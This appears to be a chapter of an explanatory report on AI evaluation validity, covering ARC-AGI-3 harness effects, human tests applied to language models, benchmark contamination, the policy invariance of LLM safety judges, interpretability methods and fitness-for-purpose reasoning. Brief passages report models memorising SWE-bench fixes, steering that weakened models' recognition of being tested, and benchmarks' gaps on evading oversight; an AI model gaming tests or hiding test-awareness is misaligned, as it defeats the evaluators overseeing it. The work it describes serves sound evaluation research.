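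The score also depends on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the Provider Adapter harness.

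| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result at any effort | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter scores are a better guide for a company that will run the model with the same settings. They are useless for deciding whether GPT-6.2 is better at these games than GPT-6, or whether more reasoning helps, because all the scores are at the ceiling. Both differences are clear on the Standard harness, which measures how well a model plays when its own notes are its main memory. The Standard harness is also the better choice for comparing models from different companies.

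The harness used to run a benchmark can affect a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored only 7.8% in the official test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so without it the model had to work out the game again at each move. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

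François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, responded that general-purpose settings are fair if any customer can use them, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). He accepts that companies may use different settings under this rule, as long as they report them and the cost. There is good evidence for excluding purpose-built harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score measured the makers' understanding of that game.

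News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%, so the article's headline gives the harness too much credit. The adapter does matter a great deal, since Astra scored 96.7% with it even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". But similar settings got GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the remaining improvement.

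### Tests calibrated on people

Developers have reported their models' results on bar exams, university entrance tests and personality questionnaires. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that such results say little about human traits in a language model. Their argument has four steps:

1. The makers of a psychological test choose its questions and scoring by studying the answers of a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
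2. A score indicates a trait only because, in that population, the answers depend on the trait in a known way.
3. Language models don't belong to that population. Their answers may depend on other things, and the trait may not exist in them at all.
4. So nobody should read a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without first showing that the test works the same way for models.

Showing this means testing for measurement invariance. People and models with the same level of the trait must be equally likely to give each answer. In the simplest version, researchers describe the answer to a question as

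answer = baseline + loading × trait + error

and compare the loadings. Among people, the answer to "I am talkative" should have a high loading on extraversion. If its loading among language models is close to zero, the answer reveals nothing about their extraversion. Sühr and colleagues compared loadings on a personality test, and they differed between people and models.

An average score close to the human average is poor evidence that a personality test works on a program. Suppose a program answers "agree", or 4 out of 5, to every question without reading it. Personality tests reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against extraversion. If half the questions are reversed, the program gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, an average of 3. The human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program's score would look normal.

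A test can be revalidated for a new population, as psychologists do when they translate one for another country. Sühr and colleagues agree, so their argument is weaker than their slogan. It rules out reusing the human calibration, but not the questions. They doubt, however, whether revalidation is feasible for models. A public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals, like a sample of 4,500 people from a handful of families. It is also unclear whether one model counts as an individual or as a whole population, since instructions can easily change its persona. Jung and colleagues found that models' results on sexism and racism questionnaires did not carry over to the models' behaviour.

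How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that a model answered 90% of the bar exam's questions correctly needs no calibration on people, but the claim that it is as fit to practise as a person who scored 90% does. The exam tests only part of a lawyer's work and relies on the fact that people who pass can usually do the rest. For example, a person who passes almost certainly knows not to invent a court case. Scores for anxiety or extraversion can support only the second kind of claim, since the number of times a model ticked "agree" is of little interest in itself.

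Sühr and colleagues extend the point to comparisons between models. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 80% in law and 50% in chemistry, and model B gets 70% and 95%. A scores higher on the two subjects together, with 75.6% to B's 73.7%. If A's developer has trained it specially on legal texts, the total no longer indicates the same mixture of abilities in both models, and calling it "general intelligence" favours A for no good reason.

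### How scores go out of date

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months. Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual competition on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. METR published its time horizon in March 2025, and the notice about unreliable measurements followed 14 months later.

A benchmark has served its purpose once the best models all score at or near the maximum. Earlier scores are still correct, and a perfect score still shows that a model can do the tasks, but ranking the best models again requires harder tasks.

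Training on the items does more damage, because new scores then mean less than old ones did. A score of 70% from a model that had never seen the tasks may be better evidence of ability than 90% from one that memorised fixes, as some models did with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping items secret delays this. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and for open models it uses only hosting companies that can promise not to retain the data. But a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar tasks, which raises scores without any leak. One remedy, mentioned by Sühr and colleagues, is to give all the models the same extra training on that type of task before testing them. Outsiders often can't train closed models further, so they can't apply this remedy to them.

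New kinds of model can also make a test obsolete even if its items are still secret and difficult. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was partly about this. Evaluators then have to choose between keeping the set-up, which handicaps the new model, and changing it, which breaks the comparison with older scores. Rerunning a few old models under the new set-up restores the comparison, if their providers still offer them.

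An ageing benchmark may still rank models correctly when its percentages are no longer meaningful. Sühr and colleagues cite studies in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. They add that a stable order depends on the models having been trained on the same data, which is rarely true of competing companies' language models.

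### A domain statement for a benchmark

The makers of a benchmark can publish these limits along with the scores. For an invented benchmark of 400 commercial contracts, in which a model has to find the faulty clauses, the statement might read:

| Condition | Where the score can be read |
|---|---|
| Ability range | Between 10% and 90% of clauses found. Above that, report "over 90%" and do not rank models |
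| Set-up | No web search; private reasoning retained; at most $2 per contract. List results from other set-ups separately |
| Kind of subject | General-purpose language models. Not checked for models specially trained on contracts; not comparable with lawyers' exam results |
| Period | Contracts written in June 2026, 300 of them unpublished. Review by March 2027, or sooner if scores on the published contracts pull ahead of the rest |

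If a vendor says its product scored 96% with web search on, a law firm can tell that the score should be listed separately from scores obtained without search, and that it is no reason to prefer the product to one that scored 93% without search.

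## What verdicts and scores depend on: invariance tests and mechanistic interpretation

Two judges can have the same error rates for different reasons, and the error rates alone don't reveal the difference. Suppose the company with the health chatbot tries two judges on the same labelled answers, and each catches 90% of the unsafe ones. Judge A compares the advice with what it has learned about medicine. Judge B relies mostly on whether the answer tells the patient to see a doctor, as most safe answers in the sample did and most unsafe ones didn't. The developer then trains the chatbot to end every answer with "please see a doctor". Judge A works as before, but judge B now passes nearly all answers, including those that recommend lethal doses.

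### Why a mechanism might justify trust

The OECD's fifth principle asks for a mechanistic interpretation of a QSAR model, if possible. The argument for wanting one, in chemistry or AI, goes like this:

1. Evaluators check an instrument on a limited set of cases, and people then use it on different ones.
2. The results carry over to a new case if whatever produced the right answers in the test also operates there.
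3. Someone who knows what produced the right answers can often tell whether it operates in a new case.
4. So knowing the mechanism can justify trust, or distrust, in cases nobody has tested.

The third premise is the weak point, because plausible explanations are easy to invent. If judge B had reacted to exclamation marks, someone could have explained that dangerous advice tends to sound excited. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often show that an explanation is understandable but pay less attention to whether it is correct. This practice rewards persuasive explanations.

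It matters whether a chemist proposes an explanation before or after choosing a model's descriptors. Many mutagens bond with DNA by accepting electrons, so a chemist who builds a model around how readily molecules accept them has made a prediction that the data could contradict. If the chemist instead lets software pick the best five of several thousand descriptors, and then looks for a reason why they might be connected with mutation, there will nearly always be one to find. That explanation may be true, but it needs a fresh test.

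Another objection is that an instrument can be useful before anyone knows how it works, as thermometers were. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a "pragmatic" school that judges research on model internals by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on one task is evidence about others only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. For example, some edits to a model's stored facts stop working when the user paraphrases the question. The reply is convincing for cases nobody can test. But if the company can have experts label the new chatbot's answers within a week, those labels are better evidence than any explanation.

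An LLM judge's verdict should depend only on the output and what the written grading policy requires. This makes the policy the closest thing to a mechanism fixed in advance, since nobody designs the judge's actual mechanism. Evaluators can test from outside the model whether verdicts depend on anything else.

### The same policy in different words

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran such a test on judges that read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then label the record "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers changed the policy but not the records.

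Some of the rewrites kept the policy's meaning but changed the grammar, swapped "must not" for "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions from the individual rules into a section at the front. Three people compared the rewrites with the original on six points, such as the strength of the obligations, the exceptions and the burden of proof. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point.

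LLM judges also change some verdicts when the same prompt is run again. Weng and colleagues therefore ran every original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which identical runs disagreed from the rate at which equivalent rewrites changed verdicts. This correction removes most of the apparent effect for GPT-5.4 mini, because each kind of rewrite changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts and 6.8% changed between identical runs.

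| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Excess changes, all equivalent rewrites | Excess changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

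The paper's headline maximum is DeepSeek's 9.1%, but its detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini after grammatical changes. Gemini also returned many malformed replies to the rewritten policies, and counting each as a changed verdict raises its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, had no excess.

A program that ignored the policy would get a perfect score on this test. The last column reports a second test, in which verdicts should change. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for instance by forbidding only "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". Across the five judges, 516 verdicts changed, 515 of them from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge has to pass both tests before an evaluator can conclude that its verdicts depend on the policy's content and not its wording.

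In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges distinguished meaningful changes from meaningless ones fairly well, though not well enough for a close comparison between two agents. DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the meaning changed and an excess of 3.5% when only the wording did. Even for Gemini, the ratio is more than four to one when malformed replies are excluded. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to both kinds of change with comparable strength and can't tell them apart.

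The strictness test can't rule out a judge that simply became lenient about everything, because its verdicts would also change in the right direction. The number of changed verdicts matters too. In the main sample from this benchmark, human raters gave half of the records different labels under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 records used here had the same mix, roughly 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141 and Claude Haiku changed 64.

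### Changes on clear cases, and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues also looked at where the changes occurred, calling a record clear if its human labels were the same under both standards. For the four smaller judges, between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear records after an equivalent rewrite, where no change is justified. They treat these figures as upper bounds because moving the exceptions may make a different rule stand out.

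These percentages are shares of the changed verdicts only. Half the records were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30% of the changes would fall in this category if they were random. DeepSeek's 43% is therefore a bad sign and GPT-5.4 mini's 18% a fairly good one. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning it did, so most of those changes are probably the same random variation, although Weng and colleagues count the 31% against it. Its weakness is inconsistency between runs, which taking a majority vote over several runs would reduce.

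A changed verdict can also correct an error. In one case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a judge called this "unsafe" in every run under the original policy. The judge switched to "safe", the right answer, because an irrelevant exception moved to the front of the policy, which should not have affected the verdict.

To report such results, Weng and colleagues propose a Judge Card, which lists the outcome of each test alongside the model version, the number of reruns, the rule for extracting the verdict and the date. It also includes a total, which can't fall below zero:

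score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess changes + 0.3 × share of strictness changes in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of changes on clear cases)

GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54 and DeepSeek 0.28. Sol loses all its points on the clear-case share, so it ranks below GPT-5.4 mini, whose verdicts depended slightly more on wording. Weng and colleagues chose the weights and publish the components so that readers can apply other weights. The components are the useful part, but they apply to one policy only, because GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest excess under the first policy the researchers tried and the largest under another.

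### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

A judge's verdicts can follow changes in strictness yet change little when the definition of "unsafe" changes. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges requests in five languages that people might send to a chatbot, and asked whether each was safe.

They first removed the safety policy from the prompt. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02, and if anything it fell. The judges had evidently learned much the same policy in training. Measuring their agreement with experts under that policy would therefore have given a good result without showing whether the judges had used the instructions.

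The researchers then changed the policy. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, including "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain this. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but told the judges to sort requests into "class 1" and "class 2", without mentioning safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of harmful requests unrelated to sport wrong. So the word "unsafe" makes judges apply a boundary learned in training, which the written policy only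 partly overrides.

This seems to conflict with the large changes that Weng and colleagues recorded. However, their sample deliberately included many borderline records, and a lenient policy only moves a threshold the judge already has. Alloula and colleagues used policies that contradicted what the judges had learned about whole subjects. A clinic with an unusual rule, such as treating any answer without a hospital warning as unsafe, should therefore test its judge on answers where that rule changes the verdict.

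Judges responded better to new facts than to new policies. For English requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. In the other languages, explanations brought no consistent benefit, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. Verdicts changed more often for requests with rare words, which is consistent with context mattering mainly when the judge lacks the relevant information. Judges that used new information did not reliably follow new policies, so evaluators have to test for each separately.

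### Probing, ablation and steering

Tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs can show that an irrelevant feature affects a verdict, but evaluators have to think of that feature first. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look there for what the verdict depends on.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it uses the weights it learned in training to represent every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in space, and often find that a property of the text, such as its length or tone, corresponds to a direction in that space.

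Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information. The researcher collects activations for many texts with known labels, such as "long" and "short", and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information. As a control, the researcher can shuffle the labels and check that the probe then fails.

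Ablation removes something and measures what changes. The researcher can set weights to zero, or delete one direction from the activations. With h for the activations and w for the direction:

new h = h − (h·w / w·w) × w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), removing the component of h along w leaves (0, 4). If w represents length and this removal changes the verdict, length had some influence on the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, length may still matter, because the model can also encode length elsewhere.

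Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model works:

new h = h + α × v

Researchers used such interventions to weaken models' recognition of tests. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can control the output, but Joshi and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, or that the direction stands for a single concept.

Barez and colleagues set out three criteria for claiming that part of a model is responsible for a behaviour. The part is necessary if removing it weakens the behaviour. It is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers replace the activity of all other parts with neutral values. It is specific if interfering with it affects this behaviour much more than others. They recommend comparing each result with the result for randomly chosen parts of the same size. Few explanations meet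 the whole standard. A typical one accounts for 60% to 80% of the behaviour, since models often have several routes to the same output.

Researchers don't always keep to such distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. For instance, a claim might describe something a probe had found as something the model uses.

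### What a judge contains and what it uses

A judge's activations can contain much more information about which answer is better than its verdicts reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open judges on pairs of answers in which the more polished answer was deliberately the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

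A good part of the probe's original 84.6% score came from surface features such as length. Simply preferring short answers would be right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features and retrained the probe, it scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. So the judges did contain other information about which answer people preferred. Across eight benchmarks, probes helped most where length predicted the human label. They didn't help on two tasks in which judges graded one answer at a time.

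Interventions on 41 of the judges identified some causes of their mistakes. Disabling a few targeted components reduced their preference for answers in a particular position by 33% to 54%, while disabling random components reduced it by about 3%. This is good evidence that the preference depends partly on the targeted components. Removing the direction representing length eliminated the judges' bias towards long answers, but they agreed with people no more often than before, so removing a bad influence doesn't by itself make a judge respond to the right things.

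The output format can also make a judge's verdict differ from its internal evaluation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates how much each connection inside a judge contributes to the rating. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe a shared evaluating part in the middle and later layers that feeds fragile branches for the different output formats. A judge could therefore grade the same answer differently depending on how it has to report the grade.

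### Directions that lower a score

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the internal effect of cues that should not influence a grade. They added seven types of cue to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, such as the prefix "GPT-2:" or a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Seven judges graded the answers from 1 to 10 with and without the cues. Unfavourable cues lowered the average grade by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had little effect overall.

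To find the directions, the researchers compared the same answer with and without the cue, using pairs in which the cue had shifted the grade by at least two points, mainly in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the plain answer's activations from those of the answer with the cue, and summarised the differences in several ways. For another estimate, they trained classifiers to separate plain answers from strongly affected ones. The two approaches gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would be close to 0. They clearly found something in common, but a cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, so it is imprecise to speak of a single bias direction.

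The next experiment tested steering with three of the unfavourable cues. Adding the direction to a plain answer's activations lowered the grade as the cue would have, and subtracting it from an affected answer's activations restored the grade nearly to its original level. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the result.

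The evidence for specificity is mixed. Replacing one cue's direction with another's cut the effect by at least half, but the wrong direction still had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. Since the researchers had selected pairs with large changes in grade, each direction may partly represent lowering the grade in general, rather than responding to its particular cue. The evidence for necessity would be stronger if subtracting the direction didn't change the grades of plain answers. Otherwise, subtracting it may restore a grade only because it raises grades in general, which offsets the drop. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to control biased grading, not that biased grading normally depends on it. This is a weaker sense of "sufficient" than Barez and colleagues' criterion, because the rest of the model was working normally.

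In the study's most useful result, the researchers trained a simple formula to predict, from the activations along these directions, whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Trained on six of the benchmarks and tested on the other three, including BBQ, the formula reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. A more complex predictor did better on the six training benchmarks (0.93 against 0.85) but worse on the other three (0.75 against 0.82).

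This result fits the argument for mechanisms, since knowledge from tested cases carried over to untested ones. But only the questions were new. The same seven types of cue appeared throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the knowledge carries over to new types. The comparison with the text reader also favours the internal method, which had learned from labelled failures, while the text reader had seen no examples. A fairer comparison would use a text classifier trained on the same failures, which might do well just by detecting the note about reviewers.

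### Disabling abilities to find out what a benchmark needs

Researchers can also use ablation to study benchmarks. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had an OpenAI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who saw a sample of the questions identified the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

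For each ability, the researchers estimated how much each weight in Llama-3.1-8B contributed to answering that ability's questions, by multiplying the weight by the rate at which the model's error would change with it. They set the top 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero and ran the damaged model on ten popular benchmarks. The impact of an ability is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

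impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on a four-choice benchmark falls from 70% to 61%, the impact is 9/45, or 0.2.

The profiles often did not match the benchmarks' labels. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction. GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, depended most on stored knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage are related. Programming benchmarks drew on nearly every ability. Disabling knowledge or quantitative reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by one or two points. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to distracting associations, but it may be chance.

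The published accuracies give a reason for caution. Disabling "quantitative reasoning" lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Factual questions hardly need six times as much quantitative reasoning as school mathematics. More likely, the disabled weights served several functions, or the model had other ways to do arithmetic. Apart from the experts' check, Kim and colleagues validated their method by showing that the model still wrote fluently, except when they disabled weights in all layers. That doesn't show how much accuracy would fall after disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights, and without this figure an impact of 0.04 is hard to interpret. The results are a reason to question the benchmarks' labels, but not enough to replace them.

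### From one model to a benchmark

Models may solve the same benchmark items in different ways, so an ablation in Llama shows at most what Llama needs for those items. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models of similar size and compared the profiles with a measure that is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with nothing in common. The average was 0.64, and they took values above 0.5 as a sign of broad consistency.

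That threshold is too low. Suppose one model's impacts rise in equal steps across the ten abilities, and another model has the same values in reverse order. After the paper's rescaling, the formula also gives these opposite profiles a similarity of 0.64. An average of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that the three models use the same abilities on the same benchmark.

Findings about judges have a somewhat better record. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that components selected for causing position bias on one benchmark also caused it on others, and that bias directions from one judge could shift another judge's scores, although each judge represents the bias differently. But outsiders can't repeat such experiments on the strongest commercial models because they can't access the models' internals.

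Anyone who can send questions to a closed model can still test whether a finding about Llama applies to it. If LogiQA depends on reasoning about time, models that do badly on a separate test of time reasoning should lose points mainly on the LogiQA questions that mention dates or sequences. Rewriting those questions to keep the logic but remove any dependence on time should recover some of the loss. If the rewriting makes no difference to the closed model's score, Llama's profile doesn't show what that model needs.

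## Whether the evidence is enough for a given decision

A company can know its judge's error rates and domain, and something about what the judge's verdicts depend on, and still not know whether to release the chatbot. A result is fit for purpose if it is good enough, given its uncertainty, for the particular decision. The OECD treats fitness for purpose as separate from reliability, because even a very reliable prediction can be useless for a given regulation.

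A model can be accurate and still predict the wrong quantity for a decision. For example, some regulations require an estimate of how long a substance takes to break down completely, but a model may predict only how long it takes to change into another substance.

Even a prediction of the right property may not be enough to make a decision. Suppose a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 mg per litre. If a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the OECD says that the prediction is not decidable, because the true value could easily be above the limit. Decidability depends on the distance from the limit as well as on the quality of the model. If a crude model that can be wrong by a factor of ten predicts 0.002, the true value is at most 0.02, so the prediction is enough to decide. A prediction of 0.09 isn't enough even from a much better model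 that can be off by 15%, because the true value could still be above 0.10.

A release threshold works the same way. Suppose the company will release its chatbot only if fewer than 2% of its answers are unsafe. Physicians read 400 randomly chosen answers and find 6 unsafe, or 1.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%, so the true rate could be above or below 2%. The whole interval would have been below the threshold if they had found 2 unsafe answers (it would end at 1.8%), and above it if they had found 16 (it would start at 2.5%). If the rate stayed at 1.5%, the physicians would have to read about 3,000 answers to get the whole interval below 2%.

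Whether 6 in 400 is enough also depends on who has to prove what. If the company must show that the rate is below 2%, it has failed and can't release the chatbot. If it may release the chatbot unless someone shows that the rate is above 2%, it can go ahead, because the 6 answers don't show that either. The OECD allows for the first kind of rule, since it also calls a prediction decidable when it is so close to the limit that nobody can rule out a concern.

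### Four inferences between an answer and a decision

Sampling error affects only one part of the argument for release. Kane's approach to validity usually divides the argument into four inferences:

| Inference | What the company assumes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge's labels match what physicians would say | Error rates on labelled answers |
| Generalisation | Other questions of the same kind would give a similar rate | A random sample of questions, with an interval |
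| Extrapolation | Patients' own conversations would give a similar rate | A trial with patients |
| Decision | A rate this low justifies release | A comparison of the benefits and harms |

Writing out the argument helps the company decide where to spend its money, because the argument is only as strong as its weakest inference. If the company has 10,000 labelled answers but has never watched a patient use the chatbot, another 10,000 labels will add almost nothing to the argument. The extrapolation inference failed in the trial with 1,298 members of the public, who did much worse with the chatbots than the chatbots did alone.

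Testing companies have had to make a similar argument about software that marks written answers. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024), by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the testing company ETS, sets out the evidence that each way of marking needs. It organises the evidence by the categories in the American testing standards, but much of that evidence supports the inference that Kane calls scoring.

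In older essay-marking systems, experts design features that match the marking rubric, such as grammar or the development of ideas, and a formula combines them to predict a human mark. Anyone can check the features against the rubric. An LLM that receives only an essay and a rubric has no such features to inspect, and no direct link to human marks unless someone has trained it on them. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want more evidence for LLMs than for older systems. The company should record why it chose the LLM and how it developed the prompt. It should also compare the LLM's marks with human ones before the test and for as long as the system is in use.

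The rules for human essay markers would suit LLM judges too. Markers have to qualify before they start, and supervisors can mix in essays with agreed marks to check whether the markers stay accurate. An evaluator could likewise mix labelled answers into each batch the judge grades, which might reveal an unannounced change to the judge by its provider.

### A dossier for one classifier

The dossier below is invented. It describes a judge that labels medical advice as safe or unsafe. A company has used the judge on 10,000 answers from each of two chatbots, A and B.

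| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | "Unsafe" means that at least two of three physicians think following the answer could cause injury or delay urgent care |
| Version and instructions | One dated version of an LLM, with the full instructions attached. One run per answer; a physician reads any answer that gets a malformed verdict |
| Domain | Single English answers of 50 to 400 words from chatbots A and B, to written questions about common illnesses and non-prescription medicines. Not pregnancy or mental health |
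| Error rates | Specificity: 97% on A, 95% on B. Sensitivity: 71% on A (about 30% to 99%), 89% on B (about 70% to 98%) |
| Invariance | Rewording the policy changed 1% more verdicts than rerunning the judge did. Adding "please see a doctor" to 60 unsafe answers changed 2 verdicts |
| Mechanism | Replacing a safe dose with a dangerous one changed the verdict to "unsafe" in 54 of 60 answers. Nobody has examined the LLM's internals |
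| Permitted uses | Ranking A and B on questions like these; choosing answers for physicians to read |
| Excluded uses | Certifying that either chatbot is below a harm threshold; blocking answers to patients; judging any other chatbot |

The error rates come from physicians who read 200 flagged answers and 200 cleared ones from each chatbot, chosen at random from each group. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives the harm rates:

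| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flagged, out of 10,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Unsafe among 200 flagged answers | 60 | 120 |
| Unsafe among 200 cleared answers | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated harm rate | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| 95% interval | 1.1% to 3.9% | 7% to 10.5% |

This evidence is enough to rank the two chatbots. The intervals are far apart, and the physicians checked the judge on both chatbots, so a difference in the judge's errors cannot explain the gap. The ranking also has a good chance of holding for patients, because it would reverse only if switching from written questions to real conversations raised A's harm rate nearly five times as much as B's.

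The same dossier isn't enough to certify that A's rate of unsafe answers is below 2%, because A's interval includes 2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the one unsafe answer among the 200 cleared answers the physicians read. It could be a fluke, or the judge could be missing more than half of A's unsafe answers. If the physicians read all 400 flagged answers and well over 2,000 of the cleared ones, the interval might fall below 2%. But certification also needs evidence that the result holds beyond single written questions, and they would still have none, because all the answers were replies to such questions.

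### What official bodies ask for

The American documents are voluntary, and most are drafts. NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on its draft practices for automated benchmarks, noting that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The international network of government institutes was still citing the draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective as well as accuracy.

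The companion document on statistics demonstrates a method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and NIST reports that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. This helps with generalisation, the second of Kane's inferences. An August draft from NIST (2026) is more relevant to fitness for purpose, since it offers a framework for building assessments suited to a particular use. The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much AI adds to what people could do without it.

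In its first guide, finished in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) asks evaluators to establish why they are testing a model before they choose a benchmark. It also asks them to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because otherwise they may tune the prompts to the test. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help evaluators when a result's uncertainty interval crosses a threshold.

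*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises advice from France's evaluation institute for evaluators with limited resources. They should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. An evaluator who did this for chatbot A would learn, before hiring any physicians, that 400 labels were unlikely to show whether the rate was above or below the 2% threshold.

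The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's requirements into commitments for developers. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must be free of faults, its results must hold outside the test, and other people must be able to repeat it.

Popular benchmarks cover few of the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to that list. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own.

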